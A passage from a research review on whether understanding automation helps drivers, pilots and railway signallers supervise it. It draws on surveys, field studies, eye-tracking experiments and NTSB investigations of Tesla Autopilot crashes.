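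The Chinese results also suggest that knowledge matters less to trust as people gain experience. Among owners with less than a month's experience, those with middling knowledge trusted their systems most, but trust did not differ significantly between the knowledge groups among owners with more than a year's experience. This may be because new owners rely mostly on what they have read or heard, while after a year they can judge the car by how it has performed.

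These surveys compared different people at one time, though, rather than following the same people through their first year. Owners who came to distrust their systems may have stopped using them, which would leave the more trusting ones to answer as experienced users. The same doubt applies to Zhang and colleagues' finding that trust and reliance increased over the first six months of use and then levelled off. The trust scale in the Chinese survey was also flawed, because one of its five items was "I am familiar with the ADAS system" (advanced driver assistance systems). Agreement with that item would rise with experience even if trust did not.

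A correlation between knowledge and low trust has several possible causes. Learning about Autopilot's limits may make people trust it less, or people who already distrust it may read the manual more carefully. Part of the correlation could also come from people giving consistent answers to questions that overlap. For example, a person who says that Autopilot needs constant monitoring is unlikely to say, a page later, that she relies on it without monitoring.

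Zhang and colleagues write that owning a Tesla led to higher trust in Autopilot, but people who already trust Autopilot are probably more likely to buy a Tesla.

How much people use a system can distort the comparison in the opposite direction, because people who rely on it more have more chances to learn about it. In China, the odds of being in the group that understood both ACC and lane centring, rather than the group with weak understanding, were less than a fiftieth as high for owners who drove less than 99 km a week as for those who drove more than 300 km.

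An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 100 people use their automation often and 100 use it occasionally. Most of the frequent users have learned its limits, and most of the occasional users have not.

| Drivers who often look away | Know the limits | Do not know the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent users | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Occasional users | 2 of 20 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
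| Everyone | 34 of 100 (34%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |

In both rows, users who know the system's limits look away less than those who don't. But if a researcher ignored how often people use the system, she would find that those who know the limits look away more, and might conclude that knowledge makes people complacent. She could avoid this mistake by comparing people who use the system equally often. She would also have to account for anything else that affects both knowledge and attention, such as caution, and surveys rarely measure all of it.

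A researcher who followed the same owners over time, testing their knowledge every month and filming their eyes throughout, could see whether they learn more before or after they start to watch differently.

### Drivers' own theories of how the car works

Drivers can form theories about why their cars brake without being taught how radar works. In *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 American drivers who had owned their cars for at least six months. Twelve drove Teslas, most of them with a beta version of Full Self-Driving, which also works on city streets but requires the driver to supervise it. Perry and Ammari call the drivers' explanations folk theories, informal ideas about how a system works that people build from experience.

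These are structural theories, since they concern what the car senses and how it decides, but most are fragments. The first column of the table lists five of them. The other two columns are inferences about how each belief might guide a driver.

| Belief | Where she would expect trouble | What she might overlook |
|---|---|---|
| The car steers by the painted lines | Faded, missing or misplaced lines | An obstacle in a well-marked lane |
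| It avoids only things that look like cones | Boxes and other debris | Mistakes in steering or speed |
| It cannot see past the crest of a hill | Crests, and perhaps blind bends | Hazards in plain view that it does not recognise |
| Too many moving things overwhelm it | Crowded streets, where it will stop | A pedestrian whom it fails to detect |
| It needs enough input to keep going | Long, empty roads | Trouble in traffic |

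The belief about painted lines is the most useful, because it connects the mechanism to something the driver can see. One man described roadworks where the painted line ran under a concrete barrier, and he had to grab the wheel and steer away. He now takes control when he sees a line disappear under a barrier. A driver who knew only that automation works poorly in roadworks would know to be careful there, but not what to look for or which way the car might steer. His case fits the prediction that people who understand a mechanism are better at knowing when to pay attention, although he may have learned this from the fright rather than by reasoning beforehand.

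The overload theory could be dangerous. The man who held it said that in city traffic, "it senses everything and it will stop". He expected the car to fail by being too cautious. A driver who believes this might grow impatient in a crowded street but would have no particular reason to fear that the car had missed a child. Perry and Ammari warn that such misunderstandings could lead drivers to trust the system wrongly or intervene inappropriately.

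Two of the theories almost contradict each other, since the problem is too much input in the overload theory and too little in the last theory in the table. The man who proposed the last theory based it on a drive across Montana and North Dakota, where his car seemed unable to keep going without other traffic, and on a general idea that machine learning needs data. The two men drove different makes of car, so both could have described what they saw accurately, but that would not make either explanation correct. Drivers have no easy way to check such explanations because manufacturers keep their software secret.

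Drivers also learned simple rules by trial and error. One found that his car was slow to reduce its speed when he left a highway for a rural road, so he intervened there. Another took over at complicated junctions because the car would start towards the wrong road. These rules are functional knowledge, and in the places where drivers learned them, they may work as well as knowing why the car behaves that way.

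Drivers' beliefs about the automation affected when they used it. One driver avoided it among crowds of tourists. Another described a motorway drive on which "you can sing and dance and eat dinner", as long as he held the wheel and looked down the road. But he also said that driving with the system was exhausting, because he had to be ready to grab the wheel at any moment. Shifting attention from easy situations to hard ones can be sensible, or it can be an excuse to relax too much in the easy ones. It is unclear from the interviews which it was, because nobody measured how often these drivers looked at the road.

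The owners could not explain everything their cars did. Several had experienced phantom braking, in which the car brakes suddenly for no visible reason. One suspected the shadows of overpasses. Another wondered whether the camera had detected a hole in the road that wasn't there, but said he hadn't worked it out. Like Kieras and Bovair's rote group, a driver with no idea of the cause cannot predict the next episode, though she can still plan for its effects. One man trusted the system less in snow because he thought such hard braking would make the car lose its grip on a slippery road.

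The theories can also come from other people. One woman used some features less after a news report about a crash that Tesla blamed on the driver's short following distance. But she said that in the traffic where she lived, other cars cut in front of anyone who left a longer gap.

*Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving* (Novakazi, 2025) suggests why a mistaken theory might last. The paper combines an online survey in four countries, a study of everyday driving followed by interviews, and two road studies that simulated higher levels of automation. Novakazi argues that people's earlier experiences, beliefs and expectations influence what they notice, so watching a system is not enough for drivers to understand it correctly. By this reasoning, a man who believes that busy streets overload his car would remember each time it stopped in one and take less notice of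 the times it drove through smoothly. After months of driving, he could be surer of his theory without having tested it.

Drivers can correct their theory of the system when they notice that a failure does not fit it. In an earlier study, Novakazi and others combined driving data from 132 people with interviews of 12 of them. They found that drivers came to understand the system better when they met situations that challenged their beliefs about it.

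Perry and Ammari's interviews show what kinds of theory drivers hold, but not how common each one is. Thirteen of the 16 drivers were men, and many were recruited through social media or at charging stations. They were probably more interested in the technology than most owners are. They also described events from memory, and may have thought of the theories they used to explain their behaviour only afterwards.

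### Six months with a new car

*An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (Carney, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022) looks at whether ordinary use teaches people a system's limits. The researchers, from the University of Iowa and the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, recruited 39 people who had just bought their first car with ACC and tested them six times over about six months. They excluded two people from the analysis because they did not keep reporting their mileage.

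The Iowa team had used this test to compare drivers with strong and weak mental models. It contained 20 true-or-false statements and three traffic scenes. In one scene, two cars were ahead on a bend, and owners had to say how ACC might behave and why. They received credit for explaining that it might respond to the wrong car because that car was directly in front. This question comes closer to testing structural knowledge than anything in the surveys, but the researchers counted the scenes among the questions about limits, so there is no separate score for explaining the mechanism.

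| Average, per cent | Week 1 | Week 8 | Week 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about functions | 89.5 | 87.5 | 87.8 |
| Correct answers about limits | 57.5 | 65.6 | 65.9 |
| Correct answers overall | 68.6 | 73.2 | 74.9 |
| Confidence in the true-or-false answers | 70.6 | 80.2 | 84.1 |

Owners knew most of the functions from the start. Their knowledge of the limits seemed to improve in the first two months and then level off. The report's abstract states that scores improved, but neither the overall gain between the first and last tests (p = 0.08) nor the gain on limits (p = 0.07) was quite statistically significant. Only confidence rose clearly, and it kept rising after week 8, when knowledge of the limits hardly changed.

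Carney and colleagues then sorted the owners by their final scores and confidence. The largest of the four groups, with 12 of the 37 people, got 67 per cent of the answers right and had an average confidence of 90 per cent. Over the six months, their confidence had risen by 18.5 points while their scores had fallen by 3.6 points. They may have grown more confident in untested beliefs because their driving was uneventful.

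Among the other groups, the two with high final scores had improved by 15 and 25 points, while the two with low final scores had got worse. Chance would produce some of this pattern even if nobody had learned anything, because the researchers formed the groups partly by final score. Someone who guesses well on the last test is more likely to land in a high-scoring group and to appear to have improved.

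After six months, 27 of the owners drove in the simulator and faced some of the hazards from the Iowa experiment, including the slow motorcycle, the roadworks and the car that drifts towards the hard shoulder. Their final test scores did not predict how soon they responded to any of the three. Carney and colleagues attribute this to the small sample, and they may be right, because a study of 27 people would detect a relationship as weak as the one in the earlier experiment less than half the time.

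The owners' scores fell between those of the strong and weak groups from the earlier experiment, and their driving roughly did too. They responded to the motorcycle later than the strong group did, but to the drifting car about as soon as the strong group and sooner than the weak one. Six months of ownership had apparently taught them less than a short, thorough lesson, at least on this test. The owners did not drive in the simulator at the start, so it is unclear how much their driving had improved.

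When the researchers pooled all three groups, people with higher scores responded sooner to every hazard. This is weaker evidence of a link than it appears, because the strong and weak groups differed in knowledge, response speed and previous experience of ACC. Pooling them would produce a correlation even if scores were unrelated to response time within each group.

### Attention over weeks of driving

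Tests and interviews do not record where people look. In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation* (2023), Strayer, Cooper and colleagues used cameras to follow 30 commuters for six to eight weeks. None had driven a Level 2 car before, and each took home one of five models after about an hour and a half of instruction and practice.

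The drivers had to leave the automation off on one random day each week. Strayer and colleagues compared driving with automation both to driving on those days and to the stretches on other days when drivers had chosen to drive manually. The people coding the videos first worked with tape over the part of the screen that showed whether the automation was on, so that knowing this would not influence their judgement.

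Drivers sent more text messages with the automation on than when they chose to drive manually, but not significantly more than on days when they had to drive manually. The researchers suggest that drivers, who used the automation less in heavy traffic, bad weather and roadworks, may also have put their phones down in those conditions. If so, the difficult conditions would explain why they texted less when they chose to drive manually. The invented example about knowledge and looking away involves the same mistake of comparing people or journeys that differ in more than one respect.

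Drivers used their phones more with each week of the study, with or without the automation. Strayer and colleagues conclude that people may have grown comfortable in the cars generally, rather than relying too much on the automation. They report one change over time as differing significantly between conditions (p = 0.03), but the F value they give, 1.18, would correspond to a p of about 0.3.

Other measures gave mixed results. Before and after the weeks at home, drivers pressed a button whenever they felt a vibration on their arm, an indirect measure of attention. On the easier of two motorways, drivers using automation paid less attention to driving after the weeks of practice, but recordings of their brain activity showed no decline. In questionnaires, the drivers said they had become more comfortable letting their minds wander but kept monitoring the car.

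*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), a study by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came closer to comparing kinds of instruction. The researchers lent Volvo S90s to 29 people for four weeks. The cars had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Before driving, two groups heard mainly about where the system works and what its limits are, while a third heard mainly about its benefits. The researchers then measured the share of time people spent on phones, food, grooming and other tasks that occupy the eyes and hands.

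| Group | With Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | With Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Driving manually, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: limits | 5.7% | 18.8% | 16.8% | 1.0 |
| B: limits | 7.4% | 24.7% | 9.6% | 0.6 |
| C: benefits | 31.8% | 33.7% | 18.7% | 7.9 |

In the first two weeks, groups A and B did fewer of these tasks with Pilot Assist than when driving manually, and in the next two weeks they did more. One possible explanation is that hearing about the limits kept people careful at first, but the effect wore off. That would match Beggiato's finding that drivers forget limits they never encounter.

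But the groups differed in other ways. Volvo changed the steering software between groups A and B, and also changed the warnings before group C started. By then, the researchers had also begun to recruit people who drove more on highways. Group B's figure for the last two weeks comes from only 36 minutes of driving with Pilot Assist, shared among ten people, so a few long episodes could account for it. The study supports the conclusion that these drivers were often distracted while using the automation, but it cannot show that the lesson made any difference.

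IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist. That figure comes from an earlier analysis of group A, so it is not separate confirmation.

### Learning what satisfies the car

People also learn how their cars monitor their attention. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) watched 14 people who were new to partial automation drive a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot monitored attention only by measuring the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. If it detected too little force, it displayed a reminder, then sounded increasingly urgent alarms, and finally slowed the car to a stop and locked the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip.

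IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings in about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, or roughly one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 per cent, while escalations to the louder alarms fell by 64 per cent. The drivers had learned how long they could wait before responding and how little they had to do, which was usually to nudge the wheel.

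Over the month, they also looked away from the road more and engaged more in other activities. The researchers coded glances only during each reminder and for ten seconds before and after it, so the results do not show how attention changed over whole journeys. The group was also small, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

Even so, this is an unusually clear case of drivers learning more about a system while watching the road less. They had gained functional knowledge: when the reminder comes and what silences it. Structural knowledge can also help drivers avoid the reminder. One man whom Perry and Ammari interviewed understood that his car detected him by pressure on the wheel, so he rested his elbow on the armrest to keep the tension constant. Neither kind of knowledge would have helped these drivers notice a stopped van.

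The reminders are an uncertain measure of attention. About half of them appeared while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Strayer and colleagues also saw warnings become more frequent over the weeks, and took this as a sign that drivers were paying less attention. In most of their cars, the warnings too depended on the steering wheel, so some of those drivers may have been watching the road while holding the wheel lightly.

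## Pilots and control-room operators

Airline pilots get far more instruction than car owners. They study each type of aircraft before flying it and train in simulators throughout their careers. They also share the work with a second pilot. Railway signallers may spend years working with the same system. If people supervise automation badly mainly because they know too little about it, these professionals should do much better than drivers.

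Pilots still miss changes in what the autopilot is doing. In a captain's account published by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008), a DC-9 had levelled off at about 34,000 feet in February 2007 when the first officer cleaned the autopilot panel with a wet wipe and accidentally switched the autopilot from holding altitude to climbing. Light turbulence disguised the slow climb, and the crew did not notice it until an alert sounded at 34,250 feet. Both pilots presumably knew what the two modes did, but they had no reason to check which one was on.

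### What pilots knew about the autopilot's logic

An airliner's flight management system is a computer that flies a programmed route using the autopilot and the autothrottle, which moves the engine controls. At any moment it is in some combination of modes, such as holding an altitude or following a calculated descent path. Some modes change without a command from the pilot.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested how well 20 airline pilots understood the flight management system on the Boeing 737-300. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service and six were finishing their training on it. Each flew a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco while an instructor introduced problems and asked questions.

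Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but the group did much worse in unusual situations. When asked how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots, 16 described only pulling back the throttles and braking. They also needed to disconnect the autothrottle, which controls the engines until the aircraft reaches 64 knots and would otherwise push the throttles forward again. Three of the 16 recognised the omission when the researchers asked about it directly. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, meaning that the pilots knew the fact but did not use it when they needed it.

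Seven pilots did not know how to leave the automatic approach mode once the aircraft had locked on to the landing signals, though they might need to if a controller ordered a sudden turn to avoid other traffic. Experience in service made little difference to most of these gaps in knowledge. Such situations are rare, and the system gives pilots little feedback to help them correct a mistaken idea. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

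Sarter and Woods describe their subject as the system's "functional structure", meaning how it behaves in different flight situations, so most of their questions tested functional knowledge. But the two kinds of knowledge overlap more in a cockpit than in a car with radar, because the mechanism that matters to a pilot is often the set of rules the software follows to change mode, such as what it does at 64 knots.

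*What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a Boeing presentation, describes pilots as having a limited set of procedures but no framework for reasoning about the system. Training for a new aircraft covered the basics, and airlines expected pilots to learn the rest on the job. An international review led by the US Federal Aviation Administration also found that pilots too often had a limited understanding of the automation's operating principles and behaviour, according to the journalist David Learmount.

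### An aircraft that would not descend

Mumaw's presentation also describes an experiment that recorded where pilots looked. Ten captains and ten first officers, who all flew only the Boeing 747-400, made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles and then took a test of their knowledge of the automation. The results the researchers reported in 2000 and a 2007 journal paper by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens give the same figures for the main event and appear to describe the same 20 pilots, so this report treats them as one experiment.

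During the cruise, the researchers arranged for the aircraft to be in VNAV ALT, a mode that holds the current altitude. The flight computer calculates where the descent should begin, but in this mode the aircraft flies past that point without descending. The pilot has to restore VNAV PTH, the mode that follows the calculated path.

Only four of the 20 did so. Mumaw and Billman's *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* reports that nine of the other 16 looked at the name of the wrong mode and took no action. Many of those whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why. The remaining seven either did not look at the mode or looked while the eye tracker was losing data.

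On three other occasions, the researchers made the display show the wrong mode for that phase of flight and left it there for several minutes. According to *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020), 11 pilots looked at the first false mode and ten at each of the other two. A pilot pointed out the error in one of those 31 cases.

Pilots also failed to look at many genuine mode changes:

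| Kind of mode change | Not looked at within 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| Made by the pilot | 34% |
| Automatic and expected | 31% |
| Automatic and less expected | 40% |

In some of these failures, therefore, the pilots did not look, and in others they did not act on what they had seen. The second kind resembles the crashes on the Swedish test track, where nearly all the drivers were looking at the road in the last two seconds.

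Not knowing the modes would explain both kinds of failure. A pilot who doesn't know that VNAV ALT prevents the descent has no reason to look for those letters and learns nothing useful from reading them. The researchers concluded that gaps in pilots' understanding and displays that made the system's state hard to see both contributed to the problem. The descent is the best evidence for this, because the wrong mode had a real consequence that pilots could not explain.

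The false modes are harder to interpret. Mumaw and colleagues suggest that pilots may have looked without taking in the words, or may have understood the modes too poorly to realise that anything was wrong. Pilots may also have been watching speed and altitude. If only the display changed, as Mumaw's outline suggests, the aircraft kept flying normally and they would have found nothing to correct.

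The experiment did not vary how much these pilots were taught about the modes, so it cannot show how many more would have acted if they had understood the system better. The problem was not confined to Boeing's descent modes. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett had 12 airline pilots fly approaches using a mode that holds a chosen angle of descent. On one approach, an experimenter secretly selected a mode that holds a rate of descent instead, and the aircraft sank rapidly. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect this before the aircraft was well off its path.

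### Which indicator, and when

Mumaw and colleagues argue that good monitoring is not a matter of scanning the instruments in the right pattern. They reviewed eye-tracking research and found no such pattern for the whole cockpit, and some results conflict. In one experiment, the pilots who flew a manual approach best spent more time looking at the attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is level. In another, with the autopilot flying, the pilots who wrongly continued to land looked at it more than the others.

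In their account, a skilled pilot uses knowledge of the aircraft and its automation to predict what the instruments should show, then checks them against the prediction. To see how this works, they interviewed ten experienced pilots about difficult situations.

In one of their examples, an aircraft is cruising at 31,000 feet and has to cross a point on the way into San Francisco at or below 16,000. The controller tells the crew to delay the descent. Pilots commonly allow three nautical miles for every 1,000 feet of descent, so they need about 45 miles to lose 15,000 feet. (The paper prints the distance as 3,000 feet instead of three nautical miles, which would mean descending at about 18 degrees.) The pilot can use this rule to mark a place on the route beyond which the restriction becomes hard to meet, and keep checking the aircraft's position relative to it, taking the wind into account.

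Suppose the controller clears the descent before the aircraft reaches that place. The aircraft is now above its planned path, so the pilot expects the automation to enter a mode that descends at a chosen speed, and to change to VNAV PTH only when it gets close to the path. The displayed height above the path should also be falling quickly. From each expectation, the pilot knows which indicator to check, roughly when, and what it should show. If it shows something else, the pilot has a specific problem to investigate.

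Understanding a system could help operators pay attention at the right time. In a well-known model by the psychologist Christopher Wickens, four things influence where people look: how noticeable an indicator is, how often it changes, how much effort it takes to look at it and how valuable its information is for the task. Mumaw and colleagues point out that only the last depends on the operator, so it is the one that training can change. But the knowledge need not be deep. The 747 pilots needed to know one fact about VNAV ALT and to think of it before the descent.

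The figures for mode changes fit this account only loosely. As it predicts, pilots missed more of the less expected changes, but they also failed to look at a third of the changes they had made themselves.

Pilots can also rely on what they expect instead of checking the display. Mumaw and colleagues describe an experiment by Björklund and others in which six crews flew a simulated Boeing 737 from Amsterdam to London twice. Airline policy required pilots to check each mode change on the display and then announce it. They made 146 announcements, and in 114 of them the pilot had not yet looked at the new mode. A pilot who knows the usual sequence can announce the next mode from memory and will normally be right, but doing so does not help the pilot notice when the automation does something else. In Kieras and Bovair's experiments, people who understood the device sometimes made a similar mistake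 by declaring it broken without pressing the button.

Knowing how the automation works is also of little use to a pilot whose mind is wandering. UC Santa Barbara's *Mission Impossible?* describes an experiment in which pilots had to notice when the aircraft passed certain altitudes. They missed 25 per cent of them, and reported unrelated thoughts up to half of the times the researchers asked. They tried to save these thoughts for quiet periods but had them in demanding ones too. The task required almost no understanding of automation, so a lack of understanding does not explain the misses. Mumaw and colleagues conclude from research of this kind that telling pilots to stay vigilant will not work.

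### What the display leaves to the operator

How much an operator needs to know depends partly on what the display shows. The letters "VNAV ALT" identify the mode, but the pilot has to remember its consequence. A message that the aircraft will not begin its descent would have warned even a pilot who had forgotten how the mode works.

Some displays indicate a failure by removing symbols, and a pilot has to remember that the symbols should be there to notice that they are missing. In Sarter and Woods's experiment, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway failed during the approach. The cockpit indicated this mainly by removing the guidance symbols from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to realise what had happened, although they were looking at that display. About half knew what the failure would do to the aircraft.

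Mumaw and colleagues see newer displays, which combine more information and draw the aircraft's vertical path, as a step in the right direction. But a clearer display may not be enough, as Monsaingeon and colleagues found with drivers.

### Railway signallers

In parts of Britain, a system called Automatic Route Setting (ARS) chooses train routes through the network. It follows the timetable and uses algorithms to decide which train goes first when some are late. A signaller monitors it and can set a route before ARS does, or stop it from acting on a section of track. ARS does not show which route it will set next, so signallers must judge from experience when to step in.

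Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 signallers at work, each with at least five years' experience of ARS. A researcher sat with them for 90 minutes at a time and recorded every five seconds what they were doing. On average, they spent 48 per cent of the time only monitoring, 9 per cent intervening and 22 per cent in "quiet time", when they chatted, read or made tea. Individuals varied widely, even at the same workstation with the same trains, and monitoring ranged from 16 to 73 per cent of the time.

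The signallers also rated their agreement with 19 statements about ARS. Balfe and colleagues compared the eight people who intervened least for their workstation with the five who intervened most. Those who intervened less were more likely to agree with "I understand how ARS works", "I understand why ARS makes the decisions it does" and "I trust ARS". None of the ratings was related to the amount of monitoring. People with more quiet time were more likely to find it easy to understand what ARS does, and to believe it was right when they were unsure about one of its decisions.

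Operators who claimed to understand the system better intervened less, but they did not monitor measurably less. Balfe and colleagues see a possible risk of complacency, since operators who feel they understand a system may be more content to leave it alone. Intervening less may also have been good judgement, as the researchers did not assess whether each intervention was necessary. Among studies of working professionals, this result comes closest to matching the prediction that structural knowledge makes people check less.

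The study also measured how well signallers believed they understood ARS, but did not test their actual understanding. One result suggests that the ratings partly reflect a general liking for the system. People who intervened less were also more likely to agree that ARS "gives explicit information on its intended actions", although the researchers say it does not indicate its next route. Some signallers may have been thinking of the option to query ARS by keyboard.

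Cause and effect could also run the other way. A signaller who often sees ARS make decisions he considers foolish will intervene more, and may conclude that he does not understand it. With three activities and 19 statements, the researchers made 57 comparisons, of which about three would be significant by chance. They found nine, so there is probably a real relationship, but any single result could be due to chance.

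Rail Engineer describes a case in which train drivers complained that signals near Witham station cleared too late. Signallers responded by using a setting for non-stopping trains on trains that were due to stop there. The setting did what they wanted, so their functional knowledge was correct as far as it went, but they did not know how it would affect the warning time at a nearby level crossing. Someone can also understand one component thoroughly and still be wrong about the whole system. The designer of the route-setting system mistakenly added a rule to delay the crossing's operation, not realising that other equipment already delayed it.

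### Should drivers learn as pilots do?

Some researchers with long experience of cockpit automation argue that drivers need the kind of instruction airlines developed for pilots. They want drivers to learn how the automation works, including its modes, sensors and limits. Drivers would also learn about themselves, particularly how quickly attention fades and how badly people judge their own ability to take over. Finally, they would learn how the task has changed, which includes deciding in advance when to use the automation.

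Airlines first responded to automation by adding to the manual, which grew from 342 pages for a Boeing 727 in 1970 to about 2,700 for a modern Airbus A320. The US airline crash rate stayed roughly level between 1983 and 1996, while advanced autopilots spread to half of the fleet. It later fell close to zero while airlines were teaching pilots about automation and its effects on people.

They favour "actionable" knowledge, which helps drivers make sense of behaviour they have not seen before, over engineering learned for its own sake. As student pilots, they had to draw aircraft systems from memory and could not see the point. A driver who knows that ACC depends on a radar sensor in the grille can work out that driving through a muddy puddle might disable it. One who knows that a camera tracks the lane markings can see why a mattress on the roof might block its view. These concepts should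 also carry over to a rented or borrowed car, where the buttons are different and the driver has not read the manual.

This is a good argument about what to teach, but the fall in crashes is weak evidence that teaching it would work. These researchers see few other changes in aviation that could explain the fall, but a single national trend with no comparison group cannot separate the effect of training from everything else that happened in those years. The 747 pilots had far more training than any driver will get, and most of them still failed to notice the wrong mode. In the driving experiments, lessons often raised test scores without improving decisions about when to intervene.

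The proposal's supporters acknowledge that, in studies of driver education in American schools, teenagers who took the classes crashed about as often as those who did not. They argue that many teenage crashes involve alcohol or aggressive driving, which a class may do little to change, whereas instruction can address misunderstandings about a machine.

Training is also harder to deliver to drivers than to pilots, because airlines can require pilots to attend training and pass tests. The AAA Foundation's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025) states that most drivers receive little or no training on these systems. RAC Foundation director Steve Gooding says in the foundation's *More not less driver training needed for semi-automated cars* (2020) that drivers can learn to take over safely but that the challenge is making the training happen. Even a driver who took a good course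 would probably never repeat it, and Beggiato's drivers forgot limits they did not encounter.

Drivers also have much less time than pilots. The pilot waiting to descend has minutes to work out what the automation will do, and can ask a colleague. A driving course would have to turn knowledge of the mechanism into a few habits that drivers can use within seconds, such as looking past the vehicle ahead as soon as it begins to change lane.

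The most important indicator for drivers is also in a different place, on the road rather than on a display. The 747 pilots could have found the problem by reading a display, and drivers can detect some failures the same way. Lane centring may switch off with only a small change on the dashboard while ACC stays on, and a driver who knows this has a reason to glance at the symbol. But when ACC has filtered out a stationary vehicle, the dashboard may look entirely normal. Drivers can still use the pilots' method of predicting what should happen and then checking it, but they have to check the road.

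## What crash investigations show

Drivers who misjudged their cars on the test track hit a bag or an inflatable dummy, but the same kind of mistake has killed people on public roads, and investigators have had to work out what the driver knew. The NTSB investigated four crashes between 2016 and 2019 in which a Tesla was running Autopilot. In one, near Williston, Florida, the driver may not have known that his car could fail as it did. In another, in Mountain View, California, the driver had complained about the fault four days before the crash.

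### Williston, May 2016

A Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph on a four-lane divided road when a lorry turned left across its path. Neither the Tesla's driver nor the car itself braked, and the car passed under the trailer, which tore off the roof and killed him.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Tesla had designed the car's collision-avoidance system to detect slow or stopped vehicles ahead in the same lane, not vehicles crossing the car's path. The car's records contain no sign that it detected the trailer. NHTSA tested a Model S and a Mercedes on a track, and neither responded effectively to crossing vehicles. NHTSA closed its investigation without identifying a defect, because the Tesla had performed as designed.

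The owner's manual told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and to use automatic steering only on "highways and limited-access roads". This road was not limited-access, because side roads joined it, but Board member Christopher Hart pointed out that it was arguably a highway. The warnings that the Board quotes name types of road without explaining that the car could not reliably detect crossing traffic. A driver who knew about that limitation could have looked up at every junction, while one who knew only the rule might have thought a straight, divided road was close enough to the types the manual named.

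Nobody knows whether this driver had read the manual. The Board writes that he "either did not know of or did not heed" the manual's guidance, yet its formal findings attribute to him "a lack of understanding of system limitations". The first statement fits the evidence better. He used Autopilot on the wrong kind of road with his hands off the wheel, which a driver who understood the limits might also have done if he thought the risk was small.

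He did know that he was supposed to keep his hands on the wheel, because the car reminded him seven times on that trip. Six of the reminders led to a chime, but none reached the second, louder one. Like the new Tesla drivers whom Mueller and colleagues watched, he seems to have learned how little he had to do to stop the reminders.

### Mountain View, March 2018

The second driver was a 38-year-old software engineer who commuted along US Highway 101. At one junction, an exit lane splits off to the left, leaving a widening triangle of empty road that ends at a concrete barrier. On 23 March 2018, his Tesla Model X steered into the triangle and hit the barrier at 71 mph, and he died in hospital.

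The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's records. The painted line on the right of the triangle had faded. Tesla's engineers thought Autopilot had briefly lost track of its lane, followed the stronger line on the left, or both. Two seconds after steering left, the car no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so it accelerated from 62 mph towards its set speed of 75 mph, as ACC does when it loses its target. The collision warning did not sound because Tesla had designed it to recognise vehicles, not barriers.

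The evidence of what this driver knew is unusually good. His family and a friend told investigators that Autopilot had steered towards the barrier many times. On 19 March he texted the friend, in Mandarin, that it had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The car's records show two matching incidents, on 27 February and on the day of the text. Both times, he steered back within two seconds, with his hands on the wheel. The records did not include the car's position, so investigators inferred the location from his routine.

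He also watched videos about Autopilot in his spare time, and his wife remembered someone telling him to keep his hands on the wheel. Before a driver could enable automatic steering, the car displayed a warning not to use it where lane markings were "absent, faded, or ambiguous". The manual contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's features.

On the morning of the crash, a strategy game was open in the foreground on the driver's phone. In the eleven and a half minutes before the crash, the phone used data at about the rate that online play requires. Investigators could not tell from the logs whether he was holding the phone, but the Board concluded that the game had most likely distracted him.

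| | Williston | Mountain View |
|---|---|---|
| Time with Autopilot on | 37 of 41 minutes | More than three-quarters of 28.5 minutes |
| Hands detected while it was on | 25 seconds in total, about 1% | About 66% of the time |
| Reminders to hold the wheel | Seven, six of them followed by a chime | Two, one of them followed by a chime |
| Last recorded sign of the driver | Raised the set speed 1 minute 51 seconds before impact | Hands on the wheel until about 6 seconds before impact |
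| Time available to react | Up to 10.4 seconds with the lorry in view | 5.9 seconds after the car steered left |

None of these figures measures how long either driver had been looking away. The Board could not establish why the Williston driver was inattentive, and estimated only that the Mountain View driver had been distracted for at least five seconds. The car detected the Mountain View driver's hands on the wheel for most of the trip, although he was probably playing a game for some of it. This supports the Board's view that force on the steering wheel is a poor measure of attention.

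The Board named over-reliance on automation as part of the probable cause of both crashes. In Williston it linked the over-reliance to a lack of understanding, but in Mountain View it ruled out unfamiliarity with the car or the road as a factor. The Board also blamed the lorry driver in Williston for failing to yield. In Mountain View, an earlier crash had crushed the cushion in front of the barrier, and the Board concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if the authorities had repaired the cushion.

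### Was knowing the place enough?

The Mountain View crash shows that a driver can know where his car fails and still not be watching when he gets there. This driver knew the place and the direction in which the car would steer, so he did not have to predict the failure from a mechanism or extend a rule to a new case. Learning that faded paint was the cause might have helped him elsewhere, but would have added little at this junction.

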